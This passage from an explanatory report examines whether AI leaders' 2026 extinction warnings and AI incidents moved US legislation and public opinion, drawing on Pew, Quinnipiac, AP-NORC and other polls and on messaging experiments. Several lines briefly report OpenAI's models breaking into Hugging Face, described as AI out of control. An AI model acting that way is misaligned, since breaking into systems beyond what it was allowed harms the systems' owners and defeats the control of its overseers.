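The two-day gap and the wait of more than three years measure different things. Neither the warnings nor the Hugging Face attack had led to a federal law by the end of November 2026, when the Kill Switch Act was still in committee. Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January. He will join the House Democratic leadership then, so the bill's chances may improve for reasons unrelated to the warnings or the attack.

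How quickly policymakers act depends more on who is acting than on what prompted them. The fastest binding measure in the table came from an agency that already had the legal power to impose it, and the slowest would have to come from Congress.

An official act can also come soon after an incident or a warning by chance. If, for example, alarming incidents came to light at random times, once a fortnight on average, a bill introduced on an unrelated day would have a 13 per cent chance of following one within two days (1 − e^(−2 ÷ 14)) and a 39 per cent chance of following one within a week. In the autumn of 2026, incidents and warnings were both so common that almost any official act would have come soon after one of each.

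The warnings may also have had an effect that a count of days wouldn't show, by prompting Lieu and Moran to write the draft they had ready by 13 July. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that advocates often prepare a proposal long before anyone wants it, then wait for an event that makes people pay attention. On Kingdon's account, warnings help get bills drafted and an incident draws attention to them, so it would be a mistake to ask which of the two caused the law.

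Drafts, letters and meeting records could show better than dates whether an incident or a leader's statements influenced a bill. If legislators rewrote a bill after an incident to cover it, the incident influenced the bill's content. If the bill contains wording or thresholds that a leader had used before the incident, the leader probably influenced it. The version of the Kill Switch Act in committee in November didn't cover accidents during testing. A revision that did would be a clear sign that Congress had learned from the Hugging Face incident.

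## How the public has responded to what AI leaders say

Politicians who accuse AI leaders of spreading panic assume that the public listens to those leaders. Polls can help test this if they separately measure concern about AI, support for regulating it, and trust in the people who run AI companies. These don't always go together. Someone may fear AI but oppose new rules because they expect the government to write them badly, or may want strict rules because they distrust the executives asking for them. Most of the recent polls are American.

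### Concern about AI

How alarmed people seem depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. "Somewhat" and "potentially" make it easy to agree, since people can reasonably be somewhat concerned about a disaster they consider unlikely. When the magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, only 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). When YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI, 41 per cent said they were.

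When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about autonomous agents. Amodei's September essay was largely about agents, the concern that fewer respondents chose.

The wording of a survey question affects the size of the majority more than whether it is negative or positive. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. When pollsters offer a middle answer, many people choose it and fewer give a positive answer. In each of the Pew and Gallup surveys, only 9 per cent chose the positive answer.

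Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It most recently asked this on 22–28 June 2026.

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 per cent | 45 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 2022 | 38 per cent | 46 per cent | 15 per cent |
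| 2023 | 52 per cent | 36 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 2024 | 51 per cent | 38 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 2025 | 50 per cent | 38 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 2026 | 52 per cent | 37 per cent | 9 per cent |

Concern rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly moved since. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and the leaders' extinction statement in May 2023, so the table can't separate their effects. It suggests that three more years of warnings persuaded few people who weren't already worried. But someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times, so the question may miss changes in how strongly people feel.

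### Polls from before and after September 2026

If the leaders' calls for a slowdown moved the public, polls from late September should differ from earlier ones. The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55 per cent said it would, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and in September 53 per cent did.

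The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that the March poll reached 1,397 adults by phone and had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September margin was similar, the margin on the change is about 4.7 points (the square root of 3.3² + 3.3²). The true change could then be between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3, so a large rise in pessimism is unlikely but a small one is possible. The bigger shift came earlier, between April 2025 and March, when the figure rose 11 points, according to Bloomberg.

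Between the two Quinnipiac polls, besides the leaders' statements, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, the government restricted Fable 5, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. A rise in the figure therefore would not have shown that Amodei's essay caused it. Since the figure stayed flat, either none of these events had much effect on how people expect AI to affect their daily lives, or their effects cancelled out. The question is also a poor measure of fear of extinction, because a person can expect AI to be useful in daily life and still fear that it will eventually cause a catastrophe.

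Opinions on the pace of AI seem similarly stable in two well-known polls. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed on 17–23 February said AI was advancing "too quickly". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast in a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, conducted that poll.

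The match is partly a coincidence, because Pew's results include the 16 per cent of its sample who weren't sure, while the three answers about pace in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99 per cent.

| Answer | Pew, February | Pew, without "not sure" | AP-NORC, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63 per cent | 75 per cent | 64 per cent |
| About right | 19 per cent | 23 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Too slow | 2 per cent | 2 per cent | 8 per cent |
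| Not sure | 16 per cent | – | – |

The proportion of Americans who think AI is moving too fast rose by 1 point or fell by 11, depending on how one counts unsure respondents. The two organisations used different panels and questions, so neither figure shows a trend. Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast well before Amodei and Altman said so. YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent held this view on 9–11 May.

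The gap between the parties may have changed more. At the end of May, YouGov found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In the AP-NORC poll, the figures were 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, a gap of 22 points. Ten days before that poll began, Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Republicans may have followed their president, in which case his reassurance moved more people than the executives' warnings did. But the wider gap could also come from differences between the pollsters, and to confirm a real change, one of them would have to repeat its own question.

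Some reporters drew firmer conclusions. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared four days after Amodei's essay. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) cited a Politico poll as evidence that most Americans believed the AI leaders' warnings. A single poll can show that people agree with the leaders, but it can't show that their views came from the leaders.

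Pew's *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people now worry about the pace of AI, and that young adults are driving a rise in concern about its effects on the environment and education. Company leaders rarely warn about either subject, so young adults probably didn't get those worries from them.

### Support for regulation

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and even more want it regulated. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91 per cent thought it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Eighty-six per cent favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent were against. Given four options for the pace of development, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 per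 cent wanted them to slow down. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

This demand predates the leaders' September appeal. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March, according to its *AI Topline*. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 per cent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites an earlier YouGov poll of 1,001 voters, from July 2023, in which 70 per cent agreed with the exact wording of the extinction statement the leaders had published two months before. The leaders who signed the statement may have influenced that result, but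 by 2026 they were asking for something most voters already wanted.

Just Capital's poll *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (August 2026) found that 72 per cent of Americans would back a pause or a slowdown to leave time for closer checks on each new model. Half of these supporters backed it strongly and half somewhat. Support was 78 per cent among the people who use AI most often, so unfamiliarity with the products doesn't explain it.

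These questions understate the drawbacks of regulation. They include slower development but not higher prices or a longer wait for a useful medical tool, and support would probably fall if those were added. Competition with China, the objection to regulation that politicians raise most, seems to matter less to the public than to Washington. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China.

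Voters can also support a rule without caring enough about it to let it decide their vote. In *The Argument*'s poll, only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of the 27 per cent who thought extinction likely, all but about 2 points left AI off their list. AI was therefore a top issue for roughly 7 per cent of that group, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else. Rounding makes both figures rough, but people who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a political priority. A senator who ignores the leaders' warnings therefore risks few votes, which may help to explain why there is still no federal law on safety standards, even though 86 per cent support them.

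Many people also doubt that the government could regulate AI effectively. Pew found in February that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in it to do so, up from 62 per cent in 2024. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 per cent preferred the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans. "Independent" standards may be popular partly because people want to keep both politicians and companies out of the decision.

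### Trust in the companies and their leaders

Few Americans trust the company leaders who warn about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3 per cent had a lot. In February, Pew asked about the companies instead, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence that they would develop and use AI responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). The 15-point difference may reflect the different questions rather than a fall in trust over the summer, because a person may think better of a company than of its chief executive.

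Other signs also point to weakening trust. Gallup found that attitudes towards AI cooled in 2026 after improving for two years. The change was especially strong among young adults, who became more sceptical about how businesses use AI.

A poll of young adults allows a rough comparison between leaders who warn about AI and leaders who reassure people. In August, CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 71 per cent didn't trust Zuckerberg, who reassures people, while 70 per cent didn't trust Musk and 69 per cent didn't trust Altman, who both warn them. These differences are too small to be meaningful in a sample of that size. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who also reassures people, was rated best, with 35 per cent trusting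 him. Alex Karp of the software company Palantir was rated worst, with 81 per cent distrusting him. The poll provides no evidence that warning people earns an executive their trust, though these men are famous for much besides their views on AI risk.

Many people evidently distrust AI leaders but share their concern about human survival. If 73 per cent of adults are concerned about human survival and 74 per cent distrust AI leaders, at least 47 per cent (73 + 74 − 100) must be in both groups. By the same arithmetic, at least 60 per cent both distrust the leaders and want independent safety standards.

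There are two plausible explanations for this. People's fears may come from films, news of incidents or worries about their own jobs rather than from executives. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press, worried most about self-driving trucks, and he mentioned *The Terminator* when he talked about robots killing people. Alternatively, people may believe the executives' warnings because they distrust the executives, reasoning that a company wouldn't admit to a danger unless it was real. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations with experiments, but not with polls.

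### Experiments on risk messages

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Their three online experiments, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025, had more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

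The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of one but didn't reduce their concern about present harms. Participants remained much more worried about biased decisions and job losses than about the end of humanity.

The university's account gives the direction of these effects but not their size. If the researchers divided 10,000 people equally among three experiments, each with three kinds of headline, each group would have about 1,100 people, and a comparison between two groups would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. An experiment of that size would reveal a large distraction effect but could miss a small one. Reading a few headlines is also a much weaker treatment than years of news coverage. Even so, people who think that extinction warnings distract the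 public from other worries now need evidence of their own.

Warnings that frighten people may not make them act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction is a poor subject for campaigners and give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI rapidly improving itself seems unrealistic. They also engage more easily with dangers that resemble something in their own lives. Internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the 2023 extinction statement and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

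Trippenbach and colleagues then tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly picked messages and chose the most and least compelling message in each set. Overall, messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst, though existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

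This method ranks messages well but can't show whether any of them works. Suppose a message appears 3,500 times and people choose it as the most compelling 700 times and the least compelling 1,050 times. Its score is (700 − 1,050) ÷ 3,500 = −0.1. Participants have to pick a best and a worst message every time, so the scores average zero whether all 18 messages would make people sign a petition or none would. Participants also judged only what was compelling, and nobody checked whether they later wrote to their representatives. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad sentence can greatly lower a theme's score. The low score for mental health came mainly from a single message about an AI therapist.

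Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, and its fieldwork was done before the Hugging Face attack gave people a concrete example of AI out of control. Even so, its main finding agrees with the Zurich experiments. In both, people cared more about harms close to their everyday lives. This suggests that Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs may have affected the public more than anything he has written about extinction.

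A survey at a Harvard event in March 2026 had a more striking result, but the evidence is much weaker. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about why advanced AI might kill everyone. He then answered questions for about 50 minutes, first from a moderator who raised counterarguments and then from the audience. The organisers asked attendees before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Among the 89 people whose two answers they could match, the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

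Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who knew a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

The general public might not respond the same way. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only about half of the roughly 180 people present were in the matched sample. No comparison group heard a different talk. People answered the second survey straight after the event, when they may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, and nobody surveyed them again a month later. Soares also co-wrote the paper, so he was helping to measure his own persuasiveness. At most, the survey suggests that an hour of argument can change the views of people who are new to the subject and willing to listen.

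### Testing who gives the warning

None of these three studies varied the speaker. The Zurich researchers varied the subject of the headlines, Trippenbach and colleagues varied the theme of the messages, and the Harvard audience heard only Soares. He runs a research institute and has no AI product to sell, so the audience's reaction to him is a poor guide to how people react to Altman.

A direct test would give three groups the same warning, attributed to an AI executive, an independent scientist or no one. A fourth group would read something unrelated. Researchers would measure concern, support for regulation and trust separately, and ideally also offer people a petition to sign. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference from a starting level of 50 per cent, they would need about 1,570 people in each group, or 6,300 in all, which is fewer than in the Zurich experiments.

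If the executive's name made the warning less persuasive, distrust would be weakening the message, and leaders who want people to take the risk seriously would do better to let independent scientists speak. If the name made the warning more persuasive, people would be treating it as an admission. If it made no difference, the argument over the leaders' motives would matter much less to public opinion than both sides suppose. Researchers could also vary whether the executive has just announced a step that hurts the company's business, such as delaying a model, to see whether the public notices such steps at all.

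### Chris Lehane's charge

In April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that people who make alarming statements about AI were being irresponsible. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him telling the San Francisco Standard that such ideas "do have consequences" once people voice them. He criticised both the "doomers", who he said have a very dark view of humanity, and the optimists who promise everyone a life of leisure in a house by the beach. He wanted companies to explain much better how AI would help people and their families.

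Lehane spoke shortly after two acts of violence. The week before Angelo's article appeared, a 20-year-old man from Texas had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. The authorities found a manifesto in which he threatened murder and warned that AI would make humanity extinct. In Indiana, somebody had fired 13 bullets into the home of a city councilman who supported a local data centre, and left a sign reading "no data centers" on the doorstep.

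The attack on Altman's home supports the charge better than the Indiana shooting does. The manifesto repeated a fear that AI leaders have expressed in public, although its author could have learned it from books, websites or films. The sign in Indiana was about a data centre, and local anger over data centres has little to do with the executives' warnings about extinction.

Polls can't settle whether warnings lead to violence. If a warning pushed one listener in ten million towards an attack, a survey of 2,000 people would almost certainly miss it, yet in a country of more than 300 million it could mean about 30 attackers. The charge that warnings lead to violence therefore deserves to be taken seriously, even though most frightened people do nothing. It gives speakers a reason to condemn violence clearly and offer lawful ways to act on the fear, but a much weaker reason to keep quiet about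 a danger they believe is real, since silence can also do harm if they are right.

Lehane had a stronger case when he complained that people had predicted extreme things that hadn't happened. Angelo cites a February study of 6,000 executives, most of whom had seen little effect from AI on their operations. American employers added 178,000 jobs in March. A leader who repeatedly predicts mass unemployment by a certain date will lose credibility if it doesn't happen, and may frighten many people needlessly. This is an argument for more careful forecasts, including optimistic ones such as promises of a three-day working week.

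Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, drew a similar conclusion from the September poll, that the industry "needs to give people a reason to welcome AI". But this remedy may not work, because the explanations of AI's benefits would come from leaders whom three-quarters of Americans don't trust. If Coxon was right that executives already sound calmer in public than in private, a more cheerful message would also widen the gap between what they say and what they believe, and another resignation could expose it. OpenAI didn't keep to a reassuring message for long, as Altman was among the leaders calling for a slowdown five months after Lehane's interview.
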